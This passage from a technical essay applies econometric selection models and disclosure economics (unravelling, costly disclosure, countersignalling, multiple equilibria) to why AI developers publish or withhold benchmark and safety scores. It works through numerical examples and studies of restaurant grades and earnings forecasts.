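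In the two-group example, those limits are about 55.8 and 67.6. The published average at the lower rate is 64.6, which lies between them, so the example passes the test. An average of 69 would have shown that at least one of the assumptions was false.

Huber and Mellace apply the same reasoning to ranges of scores. As the publication rate rises, the share of all evaluations that are published with scores in a given range cannot fall. This check would catch the two developers with opposing cut-offs. At medium capacity, both publish their scores between 60 and 62, which make up 10% of all their results. At low capacity, the overall publication rate is higher, but only the second developer publishes those scores, so the share falls to 5%. With less strict cut-offs, the second developer's extra results might offset the ones the first developer stops publishing, and the check would miss the problem.

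A rejection shows that exclusion, monotonicity or both have failed, but it doesn't show which. Passing the test is weak evidence in favour of the assumptions, because small violations can go undetected even with unlimited data. In the two-group example, the true mean at the lower rate could exceed the true mean at the higher rate by almost 3 points without causing a rejection.

The limits are tighter when the instrument has less effect on publication, but small violations also bias the estimate most in that case. In the earlier weak-instrument example, with publication rates of 40% and 45%, a half-point difference in true means made the estimate 5.1 points too low. That example would still pass the check, because the average at the 40% rate is 65.1 and the limits are about 62.7 and 65.7.

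Huber and Mellace tried the test on two common instruments in data on women's wages. The first was the family's income from sources other than the woman's work, which Gronau had relied on. The test rejected it in all four full datasets, from Malaysia, Portugal and the United States. One likely reason is that people with high earning potential tend to marry each other, so a husband's income is related to the wage his wife could earn. In the Malaysian data, the test did not reject the instrument when the researchers compared only women of similar ethnicity, age, schooling and experience, but that left just 56 women.

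The second instrument was whether the woman had children, in most cases young ones. The test did not reject it in any of the four datasets, the largest of which had 53,966 women. Huber and Mellace still considered the results bad news for research on women's wages, because flexible selection models generally need an instrument that varies continuously, as income does, and the number of children takes only a few values.

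Analysts of AI evaluations would face a similar difficulty. A change in a company's reporting template and a legal duty to publish are both yes-or-no instruments. Such an instrument gives only two publication rates for results with the same traits, which is too few to estimate the shape of the bias without assuming most of that shape. The test also requires those rates, so it needs the same record of unpublished results as Heckman's method.

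## Would a developer with better results always publish more?

On ordinary benchmarks, a better result usually gives a developer more reason to publish, so single crossing in quality is a reasonable assumption. It is less reasonable for the very best results, and for tests where a high score shows that a model could do harm. In a field study in Arizona, restaurants with better hygiene grades were more likely to post them, but the cleanest restaurants posted less often than slightly less clean ones.

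### The gain from publishing

The gain from publishing a score of y can be split into three parts:

G(y) = P(y) − N(y) − C(y)

P(y) is the estimate readers form if they see the score, N(y) is the estimate the developer expects them to form if they don't, and C(y) is any other disadvantage of publishing, measured in score points.

Suppose readers' beliefs are fixed, and they take published scores at face value and treat all blanks alike. Then P(y) equals y, and N is the same for every result. If the cost C is also constant, the gain G rises by one point for each extra point of score. G therefore crosses zero at most once, and the developer publishes every score above N + C.

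A second crossing requires the gain to fall again at higher scores. That can happen if the cost rises faster than the score, or if a strong developer expects readers to think well of its model anyway. The second effect matters most when the published result is too coarse to show how strong the model is.

### How silence comes to mean the worst

Readers may interpret missing scores differently once they notice which results are missing. Suppose true scores are spread evenly between 40 and 80, publishing is free, and everyone knows that developers ran the test. If readers assume that a missing score is 60, the average, developers with more than 60 will publish. The missing scores then lie between 40 and 60, so readers lower their estimate to 50, and developers with more than 50 publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, lowers the estimate to 45, then 42.5, and so on, until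 readers assume that a missing score is 40.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller with a box that can hold 100 apples. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the seller labels the box as having at least six apples, buyers conclude that it has exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. If the seller leaves the box unlabeled, they conclude that it is empty.

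Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) proves the result for a seller who can withhold data but can't falsify it. Any seller can reveal everything, so none will let buyers underestimate their product. Buyers with correct beliefs also can't overestimate quality on average, so they must estimate every product's quality correctly.

Public tables of AI scores are mostly blank, which doesn't fit this result. One reason is that the proof assumes buyers can detect concealment. As Milgrom points out, they must be able to verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know."

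Readers' limited attention also matters. Milgrom analyses a version in which the buyer can take in only a fixed number of the seller's results. In one equilibrium, the seller shows its best results, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one shown. A launch announcement with room for ten benchmarks could work the same way.

In that case, single crossing holds for each model but the threshold differs between models. Suppose one model scores 90, 85 and 75 on three comparable benchmarks, another scores 70, 60 and 50, and each announcement has room for two scores. The stronger model's developer withholds a 75 while the weaker model's developer publishes a 60. Both publish two scores, so the developer with better results doesn't publish more.

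### When publishing is costly

Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, and Robert Verrecchia, in a 1983 paper on financial markets, showed that a cost of publishing can stop the unravelling. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, derives the threshold T from the developer that is indifferent between publishing and staying silent:

T − C = average of all scores below T

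The left side is what that developer gets by publishing, and the right side is the score readers assume when none is published. With scores spread evenly between 40 and 80, this gives T = 40 + 2C. If publishing costs the equivalent of 5 points, developers publish scores above 50, and readers assume a missing score is 45. A developer with a 48 would gain only 3 points by publishing, less than the 5-point cost. At a cost of 20 points, nobody publishes.

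According to *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001), Verrecchia later showed that the threshold is also lower for more precise information, because withholding such information does a firm more damage. Developers should therefore be more willing to leave out a noisy benchmark than a reliable one, even if both cost the same to report.

Once an AI developer has run a test, adding a row to a table takes almost no effort. A fixed cost of publishing can therefore explain missing scores only if it includes something less obvious, such as having to document the test or answer questions about it. A fixed cost better explains why developers don't run some tests at all, but those cases belong to the evaluation gate.

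### When readers can't tell whether the test was run

In 1985, the accounting researcher Ronald Dye offered another explanation, which Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed in 1988. Some firms have no information to disclose and can't prove it, so a firm with bad news can pass for one of them. This explanation fits AI evaluations better, because outsiders usually can't tell a withheld score from a test that nobody ran.

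Let q be the chance that the developer didn't run the test, μ the average true score, F(T) the share of scores below the threshold and m(T) the average of those scores. Smith gives the condition for the threshold, which in this notation is

T = [ q μ + (1 − q) F(T) m(T) ] / [ q + (1 − q) F(T) ]

The right side is the average true score when no score is published, either because nobody ran the test or because the developer withheld the result. Publishing carries no penalty here, so a developer publishes any score above that average. The table gives the solution for scores spread evenly between 40 and 80.

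| Chance that the test wasn't run | Lowest score published | Share of known results withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.3 | 18% |
| 20% | 52.4 | 31% |
| 50% | 56.6 | 41% |

Even a small doubt about whether a developer ran the test lets the developer withhold many results. But the threshold for publishing always stays below the average score, because blanks include some bad results and no good ones. If scores are spread symmetrically, developers therefore never withhold more than half of their results. A publication rate of 40%, as in group A of the earlier example, would also require a cost of publishing.

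Smith also proves that if scores follow a normal distribution, the publication rate does not depend on their average or spread. If everyone knows that a developer's models are strong, readers also expect its unpublished scores to be higher, so the developer publishes the same share of its results as a weaker rival. A high publication rate is therefore not in itself a sign of good models.

Both explanations produce a threshold, and a change in the cost or in readers' doubts moves that threshold in the same direction whatever the result, so both also satisfy single crossing in the instrument, provided the change affects all developers in the same way. As we saw earlier, a strict threshold causes problems for maximum likelihood, but the threshold blurs if costs vary in ways outsiders can't see. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) treats both explanations as special cases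 of such a varying cost and shows that a positive cost doesn't always prevent unravelling.

Removing readers' doubts could restart the unravelling. *Evaluation Cards* proposes that developers say whether they ran an evaluation on earlier versions of a model without reporting it, and what legal, procedural or strategic constraints limited publication. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers a more modest option, in which outside evaluators would announce a review's purpose and dates but not its findings. It objects that the public would learn nothing about the findings. The announcement alone wouldn't reveal them, but if the developer is free to publish a good finding and doesn't, readers can infer that the findings were probably not good.

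### Strong developers that stay silent

A developer might also withhold good news because it isn't impressive enough. *Too cool for school?* (Feltovich, Harbaugh and To, 2002) calls this countersignalling. In its example, job applicants have low, medium or high productivity, worth 400, 700 and 900 to an employer. Medium and high applicants have good grades, which they can mention at the interview. The employer will also hear from a former boss, whose recommendation is good for high applicants, bad for low ones and equally likely to be good or bad for medium ones.

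Suppose the employer believes that only medium applicants mention their grades. The employer then values a medium applicant at 700 if they mention their grades, but only 650 on average if they stay silent, because the recommendation could be good or bad. A high applicant gets 700 by mentioning their grades and 900 by staying silent. Low applicants would have to lie, and they won't if the penalty for lying is at least 300. The employer's belief is therefore correct, and the best applicants don't mention their grades. This still holds if the recommendation is wrong for a quarter of the high and low applicants, though the high applicant's advantage from silence shrinks to 12.5.

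*False Modesty* (Harbaugh and To, 2005) analyses a version closer to publishing benchmark scores, where disclosure is free and always truthful. Among people with the same good news, the weakest has the most to gain from announcing it, so an announcement can make a bad impression. Harbaugh and To tested this by checking when economics professors at California's public universities called themselves "Dr" or "Professor" in voicemail greetings and course outlines. Professors were less likely to do so in departments with doctoral programmes, where almost everyone has a PhD.

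The AI equivalent would be a leading developer leaving out an old benchmark because every serious model now does well on it, and relying on independent tests to show that its model is better. But with an exact score, unlike a PhD, readers can tell strong performers apart, because they can see that 92% is better than 85%. Harbaugh and To show that everyone discloses if the scale is fine and accurate enough. Countersignalling is therefore most likely on benchmarks where the top scores are close together, or on tests that report only pass or fail.

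### Rivals and regulators

A good result can also be useful to competitors. Smith separates news about one firm from news about the whole market. A high score may discourage rivals if it reflects an advantage they can't copy, which is one more reason to publish. But it may attract them if it shows that a new method works or that a market is worth entering.

In *Financial disclosure policy in an entry game*, Darrough and Stoughton (1990) study a firm that wants to impress investors without attracting a new competitor. As Smith explains, the firm discloses everything if the competitor is likely to enter anyway, because silence would not keep the competitor out. It may withhold good news when the competitor is undecided, which happens when entry is expensive or the market looks unpromising.

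This motive is probably weak for a model already on sale, since rivals can buy access and run the benchmark themselves. It is stronger for unreleased models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that developers might race if they saw a competitor devote more computing power to internal AI research. Seeing an unreleased model's scores could also have that effect.

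Alfred Wagenhofer's 1990 model covers any outside party that might respond to good news in a way that harms the firm. According to Smith, the model has equilibria in which the firm discloses only moderate values. For AI, the outside party could be a regulator that imposes duties on a model with dangerous abilities.

Suppose a test measures skill at finding security flaws, which customers want. Scores are again spread evenly between 40 and 80, everyone knows that developers ran the test, and publishing costs nothing up to 70. Above 70, it would bring so much scrutiny that no developer publishes, and we assume that silence doesn't bring the same scrutiny. The threshold at the lower end is then the average of all the missing scores, both low and high:

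T = [ (T − 40) × (40 + T) / 2 + 10 × 75 ] / [ (T − 40) + 10 ]

The solution is a lower cutoff of 58.3, so developers publish only scores between 58.3 and 70, which are 29% of all scores. If the best developers had no reason to hide their scores, disclosure would unravel and even the weakest would publish. Because the best do hide theirs, a missing score might be a very good one, and developers with poor scores benefit by also not publishing. The average published score is 64.1, which is 4.1 points above the average of all scores, even though all the best results are missing.

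### Restaurant grades in Maricopa County

Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Incomplete Disclosure*, studied the voluntary disclosure of restaurant inspection grades in Maricopa County, Arizona. The county's inspectors visit each restaurant unannounced twice a year. Since October 2011, they have asked the manager before each inspection whether to grade the restaurant and post the grade online. Grades run from A to D. If the manager declines, the website shows "not participating" but still lists every violation the inspector found, so the researchers could work out the missing grade.

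The researchers collected about 65,000 routine inspections under the new system, up to March 2013. Restaurants agreed to post the grade in 58% of them. The rate was 66% for inspections that earned an A, 49% for a B and 30% for a C or D. A probabilistic form of single crossing predicts this pattern.

The pattern reversed among the A restaurants. Of those with no violations at their latest inspection, 60% had agreed to post, compared with 67% of those with one to three minor violations. The difference was still about 5 percentage points after the researchers accounted for factors such as whether the restaurant belonged to a chain. Among B restaurants, the cleaner ones still posted more often.

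Bederson and colleagues attribute the reversal to countersignalling, with reviews on the website Yelp as the outside information. Among the A restaurants listed there, 46% of those that declined to post had more than 60 reviews, compared with about 22.5% of those that agreed. Clean A restaurants were especially unlikely to post if they had good reviews. A simpler explanation is that well-reviewed restaurants don't need a grade because customers already trust them, but the researchers reply that good reviews should then have discouraged B restaurants from posting too, and they did not. That is reasonable evidence for countersignalling, though it doesn't explain why a third of the A restaurants with minor violations also declined.

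The reversal makes little difference to the overall bias. Posted grades are still too favourable, despite the cleanest restaurants' reluctance to post: about 70% of them were As, whereas about 60% of all inspections merited an A. The 60% estimate follows from the posting rates and the finding that 49% of the restaurants that declined to post would have earned an A.

AI developers can hide poor results more easily than the restaurants could, for two reasons. First, managers had to decide before the inspection, so they could only guess the grade, although a restaurant with an A last time had a 73% chance of another. A developer already knows the score when it decides, so it can choose much more precisely. Second, the public could look up the violations behind a missing grade, but there is usually no public record of a withheld benchmark score.

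Restaurants also tended to repeat their decisions. Those that agreed to post at one inspection agreed at the next 81% of the time, and differences between restaurants accounted for 72% of the variation in posting decisions. If AI developers are similar, much of their reporting may follow company habit rather than a separate decision about each score.

### Different tests, different directions

For ordinary product benchmarks, most of these arguments give developers a reason to publish good scores and withhold poor ones, so published scores are likely to be too high on average. Developers may skip benchmarks that have become too easy, but this should have only a small effect, as it did with the restaurants.

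It is harder to predict which scores developers will publish from tests of dangerous capabilities. Developers may prefer to withhold high scores on weapons tests, and the published scores would then make models look less dangerous than they are. On a cybersecurity test, customers may value the same skill that worries regulators, so developers might publish only mid-range scores.

Safety tests measure how well a model refuses harmful requests or how well its safeguards resist attack, so developers and the public both want high scores. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* argues that developers may be reluctant to publish stress tests that reveal weak safeguards. It adds that publishing details of security measures could create security problems. An honest developer might therefore withhold a bad result to avoid helping attackers, and a dishonest one might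 do so to avoid embarrassment. In both cases, published results would make models look safer than they are.

For both dangerous-capability and safety tests, the expected direction of selection comes from reasoning about incentives, not from recorded cases of developers withholding such results. *Evaluation Cards* proposes that developers state their reasons for each omission. This would help to test the expected direction, although a developer could give a respectable reason for hiding an embarrassing score.

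An analyst who combines tests with opposite selection biases could miss the selection altogether. Suppose half the results are maths scores with ρσ at 4.8, half are weapons scores with ρσ at −4.8, and all have a true mean of 60. The combined published average is 60 at both of the earlier publication rates, 40% and 80%, so an analyst using Heckman's method would find no selection. Yet at the 40% rate, the average published maths score is 4.6 points too high and the average published weapons score is 4.6 points too low.

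## Does single crossing survive when there are several equilibria?

When there are several equilibria, developers could publish scores under one set of expectations and withhold the same scores under another. Single crossing in the instrument still holds if the instrument leaves each developer in its existing equilibrium and moves every publication threshold in the same direction. Economic models give reasons to doubt both conditions. Even when both hold, mixing developers from different equilibria can violate the normality assumption badly enough to make Heckman's correction useless.

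### Two equilibria with the same scores

Suppose a model scores 50, 60 or 80 on a benchmark, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, so the true mean is 69. Everyone knows the developer ran the test, and publishing the score lowers the developer's payoff by the equivalent of 8 points.

If readers take a blank to mean 50, a developer with a 60 gets 60 − 8 = 52 by publishing and 50 by staying silent, so it publishes. A developer with an 80 publishes too. A developer with a 50 would get only 42 by publishing, so it stays silent, and readers are right that a blank means 50. We call this the strict equilibrium.

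In the lenient equilibrium, readers take a blank to mean 58. The developer with a 60 then does better by staying silent, and only the developer with an 80 publishes. The blanks are therefore 50s and 60s, which average (0.1 × 50 + 0.4 × 60) / 0.5 = 58, so readers are right again.

| | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' estimate for a blank | 50 | 58 |
| Scores that developers publish | 60 and 80 | 80 |
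| Publication rate | 90% | 50% |
| Average published score | 71.1 | 80 |
| Bias | 2.1 | 11 |

The models, the benchmark and the cost are the same in both columns. Single crossing in quality holds in both, because developers publish everything above a threshold. But the threshold depends on the equilibrium, so one developer may publish a score of 60 while another withholds the same score.

Both equilibria exist when the cost of publishing is between 2 and 10 points. Below 2, a developer with a score of 60 publishes even if readers are lenient, and above 10 it stays silent even if they are strict.

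There is also a fragile equilibrium in between, where developers with a 60 withhold it one time in 16. A blank is then worth 52, which makes them indifferent between publishing and withholding. If the cost rises to 9, a blank has to be worth 51 to keep them indifferent, so fewer of the blanks can be 60s. The publication rate therefore rises with the cost, from 87.5% to 88.9%. The equilibrium is fragile because a few extra withheld 60s would make withholding more attractive than publishing, and every developer with a 60 would then withhold it.

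### What it takes for beliefs to create a second equilibrium

In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu and colleagues reduce the problem to one equation. Let x be the developer's result, c its cost of publishing, which outsiders can't see, and V the value of silence, meaning readers' estimate when they see a blank. A developer publishes if x − c is at least V, so correct beliefs require

V = E[ x | x < V + c ]

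V, the value of silence, is on both sides because more developers withhold results when V is higher. The additional withheld results are better than the ones already missing, so they raise the average of the missing results, which can justify the higher V.

This doesn't always produce a second equilibrium. In the earlier example with scores spread evenly between 40 and 80, raising the threshold by one point raised the average withheld score by only half a point, so there was one equilibrium. Bertomeu and colleagues prove that only one equilibrium has partial disclosure if the cost is unrelated to the result and the results have a log-concave density, a single-peaked type that includes the normal. The example with 50, 60 and 80 has two equilibria because a small group of bad results sits just below a much larger group of middling ones.

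AI scores could bunch like this if, say, some models used a new training method and outsiders couldn't tell which. Bertomeu and colleagues give an example with two hidden groups. A third of the firms have values around 2.7, the rest have values around 7.4, and disclosure costs 3. The equation has three solutions, with silence worth about 2.9, 3.7 or 5.8. Solving it again for a cost of 2.75 gives these publication rates:

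| Equilibrium | Rate at a cost of 2.75 | Rate at a cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 67% | 66% |
| Middle | 47% | 57% |
| Lenient | 5% | 3% |

As in the simpler example, publication in the middle equilibrium increases with the cost.

A second equilibrium of this kind also requires publishing to have a cost. Bertomeu and colleagues show that the equilibrium is unique if publishing is free and firms stay silent only because they have no result or want to hide a bad one. If readers have correct beliefs, their estimates must average to the true mean. A higher value of silence would raise the estimate for some developers and lower it for none, so only one value can give that average.

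Beliefs are therefore less likely to create multiple equilibria for ordinary benchmarks, which are almost no burden to report, than for tests whose publication brings real burdens, such as scrutiny from regulators.

### Which equilibrium would developers play?

An equilibrium selection rule picks one equilibrium when several are possible. Bertomeu and colleagues propose a rule based on neologisms, new messages that come with a suggested interpretation. In the strict equilibrium of the first example, a developer could announce that it was staying silent and that readers should treat its silence as worth 58. Developers with a 50 or a 60 would gain from this, and those with an 80 would not. Readers would have reason to believe the announcement, because the 50s and 60s do average 58. The strict equilibrium therefore fails the test, while the lenient one passes.

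In general, single crossing can survive only in the equilibrium with the highest value of silence and the least disclosure. Bertomeu and colleagues show that a higher cost never increases disclosure in that equilibrium, under mild conditions on how costs shift. If AI developers always ended up there, an instrument that changed the cost of publishing would move all of them in the same direction, even if the change made another equilibrium appear or disappear. In the first example, the lenient equilibrium appears when the cost passes 2 points, and publication drops from 90% to 50%, which is still the direction expected from a higher cost.

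Developers probably can't always persuade readers to be lenient, though. If every rival publishes a score, a company that asks readers to think well of its missing score will probably make them more suspicious. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing*, are more cautious and don't choose between equilibria, because firms and investors in a large market have no obvious way to coordinate. They also note that other common selection rules favour more disclosure.

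### When readers can't interpret scores precisely

Buyers may not know how much of a benchmark score comes from leaked test questions or a favourable scaffold. Bertomeu and colleagues model this as noise that the firm can't predict when it decides whether to disclose. The firm's true value follows a normal distribution, and disclosure has a fixed cost. There would be one equilibrium without noise, but with it there are two whenever the cost exceeds a critical level. Below that level, every firm discloses.

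The reason is that noise lets the weakest discloser benefit from other firms' results. Readers can't tell exactly how good its result is, so they rate it partly by the average of everyone who discloses. If nearly all firms disclose, readers rate silent firms very poorly, and the weakest discloser finds disclosure worth the cost to avoid that rating. If few firms disclose, readers rate disclosers highly, which also makes disclosure worth the cost. At intermediate rates, neither advantage is large enough to cover the cost.

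A rise in the cost of disclosing moves the thresholds in the two equilibria in opposite directions. When the cost rises, the benefit of disclosing must rise too, to keep the firm at the threshold indifferent. In the equilibrium with little disclosure, the benefit rises when fewer firms disclose, because disclosing then reflects better on a firm. In the equilibrium with a lot of disclosure, the benefit rises when more firms disclose, because staying silent then reflects worse on a firm.

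As an extreme case, suppose scores have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 8, and noise is so great that readers learn almost nothing from a score except that the developer published it. A developer at the threshold then compares the average published score, minus the cost of publishing, with the average withheld score. At a cost of 14 points, the publication rate can be 20% or 80%, because the averages differ by 14 points at both rates. At a cost of 16, the rate can be 9% or 91%.

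These costs are implausibly high, but the critical cost falls towards zero as noise does. Bertomeu and colleagues find that full disclosure is still the only equilibrium when noise and cost both equal one standard deviation, which would be 8 points here. With very little noise, two equilibria exist even at low costs, and in one of them nearly every firm discloses.

They use the model to explain why empirical studies disagree about whether firms with more to lose from disclosure disclose less. The explanation is reasonable, but studies can disagree for many other reasons, including poor measures of what firms stand to lose.

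### Two developers watching each other

A developer's decision about publishing can also depend on what its rivals publish. Suppose each of two developers has a reluctance to publish its result, measured from 0 to 1, and publishes if its reluctance is below a limit that depends on what the other does.

In some cases, a developer benefits from publishing only if its rival publishes too. A missing score may go unnoticed when no one has published but look bad beside a competitor's score. Economists call such decisions strategic complements. Suppose a developer publishes if its reluctance is below a limit, which is 0.7 if the rival publishes and 0.4 if it doesn't. If both developers have a reluctance of 0.5, both publishing is an equilibrium and so is neither publishing.

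In other cases, the decisions are strategic substitutes: a developer gains from publishing only if its rival stays silent. For example, the first developer to report a score on a new benchmark might get all the press coverage. Suppose a developer publishes if its reluctance is below 0.7 when its rival is silent, but only if it is below 0.4 when its rival publishes. If both have a reluctance of 0.5, exactly one publishes, and it could be either. If reluctances are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, 9% of pairs have two equilibria in each of these cases.

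Strategic substitutes can break monotonicity even if the same developer always gets priority. Suppose developer A has a reluctance of 0.68 and developer B of 0.5, and A publishes whenever either could be the one to do so. If publishing becomes less attractive to both and all the limits fall by 0.05, A stops publishing because its reluctance is above its new limit of 0.65. B no longer faces a published rival score, so it starts publishing even though publishing has become less attractive to it too.

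Balat and Han (2018), in *Multiple Treatments with Strategic Interaction*, use airlines to describe the same problem. When costs rise, Delta may replace United on some routes while United replaces Delta on others. They prove that the number of entrants follows a more regular pattern than their identities. As costs rise, the range of circumstances in which there can be at most one airline, or at most two, never shrinks.

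They also show that a large enough change in the instrument rules out swaps. In the example, a rival's score lowers a developer's limit by 0.3, so the instrument must lower all limits by at least 0.3. A developer that still publishes afterwards must have a reluctance below 0.4, so it would have published before the change whatever its rival did. None of the instruments available for AI is likely to be this strong.

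With strategic complements, raising both developers' limits never reduces publication in the equilibrium where they publish most or in the one where they publish least, so pairs that stay in either equilibrium respond in one direction. Monotonicity can fail if some pairs switch equilibria or if the instrument affects the two developers differently. Hoshino and Yanagi (2018), in *Treatment Effect Models with Strategic Interaction in Treatment Decisions*, show that an instrument with different effects on the two can move some pairs out of the outcome where neither acts while moving others into it. Monotonicity would then fail in an analysis of benchmarks that both developers left blank.

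Whether developers' decisions are complements or substitutes can depend on whether it is costly to disclose evidence or to hide it. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, study several parties who have separate evidence on the same question, such as whether current models can carry out a serious cyberattack, and who each want to push readers' beliefs in a particular direction. If disclosing is costly, a party will do so only if its evidence is noticeably better for its case than readers would infer from silence. A party at the threshold therefore expects the other parties' evidence to move readers' beliefs in its preferred direction even if it stays silent. The more the others disclose, the more attractive silence becomes, so disclosures are substitutes. If hiding evidence is costly, the reasoning reverses and disclosures are complements.

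Kartik and colleagues find that when hiding evidence already costs more than disclosing it, a larger penalty for hiding it never reduces anyone's disclosure in either the most or the least informative equilibrium. Lowering the cost of disclosure doesn't guarantee this, because one party's extra disclosure can discourage another's. Fines for concealment may therefore be a safer instrument than cheaper reporting. The result assumes that the parties' evidence is independent once the true answer is fixed, which may not hold for AI companies that use similar methods and data.

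### When single crossing survives

Let e be the equilibrium that applies to a particular model release, and let t(e, z) be the score a developer needs before it will publish, given the equilibrium e and the instrument z. The developer publishes if

y ≥ t(e, z)

If a change in the instrument z never changes the equilibrium e and never raises the threshold t in any equilibrium, every result that would have been published before the change is still published after it, so monotonicity holds. The equilibrium is one more hidden trait of the release, like the developer's attitude to risk. If the instrument is also independent of that trait, Vytlacil's equivalence applies, and a single index describes all the publication decisions. The same reasoning works if other hidden factors add noise to developers' thresholds.

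Multiple equilibria alone therefore do not break single crossing in the instrument. But the resulting index may be far from normal, as the next example shows. Half the releases are in a strict equilibrium and half in a lenient one. The true mean is 60 for both, and errors are normal within each equilibrium, with ρσ at 4.8. The instrument increases publication in both.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
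| Publication rate, strict | 90% | 95% |
| Publication rate, lenient | 10% | 30% |
| Overall publication rate | 50% | 62.5% |
| Average published score, strict | 60.9 | 60.5 |
| Average published score, lenient | 68.4 | 65.6 |
| Overall average published score | 61.7 | 61.7 |

Selection bias falls in each equilibrium, as it should when developers publish more. The overall average doesn't fall, because the lenient releases, which have the larger bias, rise from 10% to 24% of published scores. Heckman's two-step method would estimate ρσ at −0.2 and the true mean at 61.9. An analyst would conclude there was almost no selection, and the correction would slightly increase the bias.

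Monotonicity still has some value here, because the earlier formula correctly gives 61.9 as the average score of the results that the instrument brought in. But the analyst can't use the normal curve to work out that the 37.5% of results developers still withhold have an average score of 57.1.

### When it fails

In the noise model, single crossing can fail even if no developer changes equilibrium. Suppose half the developers are in the high-disclosure equilibrium and half in the low-disclosure one, and the instrument raises the cost of publishing from 14 to 16 points. The first half's publication rate rises from 80% to 91%, and the second half's falls from 20% to 9%. The overall rate stays at 50%, so the instrument appears to have no effect on publication, but the average published score falls from 64.5 to 62.5. An analyst who saw only the change in scores would probably conclude, wrongly,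 that the instrument affected true scores directly, and discard it for that reason.

Single crossing can also fail because the instrument changes which equilibrium developers play. In an earlier example, an outside evaluator moved two developers' cut-offs in opposite directions. It could also do this by changing readers' beliefs. Suppose the possible scores are 50, 60 and 80. One developer might start withholding its 60s because its buyers rely on the evaluator and stop caring about blanks, while another might start publishing its 60s because its buyers use the evaluator's list to spot missing scores.

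Single crossing still holds after a change of equilibrium if all developers change in the same direction. If they all went from lenient to strict, they would publish everything they had published before and their 60s as well. The analyst could then use the change as the instrument, provided it was unrelated to the models' quality.

When developers move in opposite directions, the estimates can be absurd. *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) gives an example with two groups, apparently of equal size. The instrument leads 20% of the first group to join a programme that benefits them by 1 on average, and leads 10% of the second group to stay out of it when it would have benefited them by 4. The average benefit for the people whose participation the instrument changes is 2, but the standard estimate is −2.

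Publication works the same way. Suppose an instrument leads half the developers to publish an extra 20% of their results, which average 55, and the other half to withhold a further 10% of theirs, which average 65. The formula for the average of the added results gives

(0.20 × 55 − 0.10 × 65) / (0.20 − 0.10) = 45

This is 10 points below the results that the instrument really added. An analyst would greatly overestimate how bad the unpublished results were.

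### Equal publication rates with different biases

Pooling causes a separate problem when an analyst compares groups with different mixes of equilibria. Suppose two groups of developers each publish 50% of their results, with a true mean of 60 and ρσ of 4.8. In one group, every developer publishes 50%. In the other, half the developers publish 90% and half publish 10%.

In the uniform group, the inverse Mills ratio is 0.798, so the bias is 3.8 points. In the mixed group, nine out of ten published scores come from developers with a ratio of 0.195 and one in ten from developers with a ratio of 1.755, so the average ratio is 0.351 and the bias is 1.7 points. Since both groups have the same publication rate, Heckman's method would subtract the same amount from both, and no single amount is right for both. Subtracting 3.8 points would leave the mixed group's estimate 2.1 points too low.

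If errors are normal and ρσ is positive and the same for every developer, the bias is always smaller when publication rates vary across developers than when every developer publishes at the same overall rate. This is because the developers that publish most of their results supply most of the published scores, and those scores have little bias.

The mistake can also hide selection altogether. A uniform group that publishes 80% of its results would have an average published score of 61.7, the same as the mixed group at 50%. An analyst who compared the two would see the same average at both publication rates and wrongly conclude that developers weren't selective.

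As with opposing cut-offs, analysing each developer separately solves the problem only if each one stays in a single equilibrium. If a developer's equilibrium varies across benchmarks, the analyst must also be able to tell which benchmarks share an equilibrium.

### What company earnings forecasts can show

Bertomeu and colleagues estimated their model on 19,060 company-years of data in which the hidden information eventually comes out. Company managers choose whether to forecast next year's earnings, and the actual earnings appear later either way. Results are measured as the difference from analysts' expectations, in standard deviations of earnings.

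Managers disclosed many very bad forecasts, although forecasts were on average 0.21 above what analysts expected. A fixed disclosure threshold would have excluded the very bad ones, so Bertomeu and colleagues let the cost of disclosure vary between managers. If these costs are normally distributed and unrelated to earnings, the decision to disclose follows a probit model, as in the first step of Heckman's method.

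Companies with better earnings were only slightly more likely to have published a forecast. The fitted probit gives a probability of 34% for a company whose earnings match expectations, 38% for one a standard deviation above and 30% for one a standard deviation below. Disclosure costs must vary greatly for the model to fit such a weak relationship. Their estimated mean is 1.8 standard deviations of earnings, and their spread is 4.0.

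Some of that spread could come from multiple equilibria. A manager discloses if x is greater than c + V, so the cost c and the value of silence V affect the decision only through their sum. Bertomeu and colleagues assume that V is the same for every company and attribute all the variation to c. If investors were strict with some companies and lenient with others, the data would show the same kind of variation.

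The fitted model also underpredicts how far published forecasts exceed expectations. With its estimates, Heckman's formula gives an average gap of about 0.11, roughly half the actual figure. The discrepancy could come from managers' optimism, non-normal errors or a mixture of equilibria, and these data aren't enough to tell which.

Even the estimated cost depends on assuming that the cost is unrelated to the result. Without that assumption, Bertomeu and colleagues find that the data rule out correlations between the two below about −0.15 but allow a range of others, each giving different estimates. The correlation is unlikely to be zero for AI tests of dangerous capabilities, because better scores bring more scrutiny.

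In an AI version of the study, outsiders' reruns of the benchmarks would replace the actual earnings, but the analyst would still need a record of which tests the developer had run.

### How to detect several equilibria in AI reporting

No published study appears to have tested for multiple equilibria in AI developers' reporting. The most obvious sign would be a correlation between different companies' decisions to publish. Suppose two developers each publish 90% of their results on the half of benchmarks where readers are strict and 10% on the half where readers are lenient, deciding independently within each half. Each developer publishes 50% overall. If their decisions were unrelated across all benchmarks, both would publish on 25% of them, but in this example both publish on 41%.

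*Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes a test based on this idea, which Áureo de Paula and Xun Tang proposed in 2012. The test checks whether players' choices are independent once the analyst has accounted for observed conditions. The choices should be independent if each player's private reasons are independent and there is only one equilibrium.

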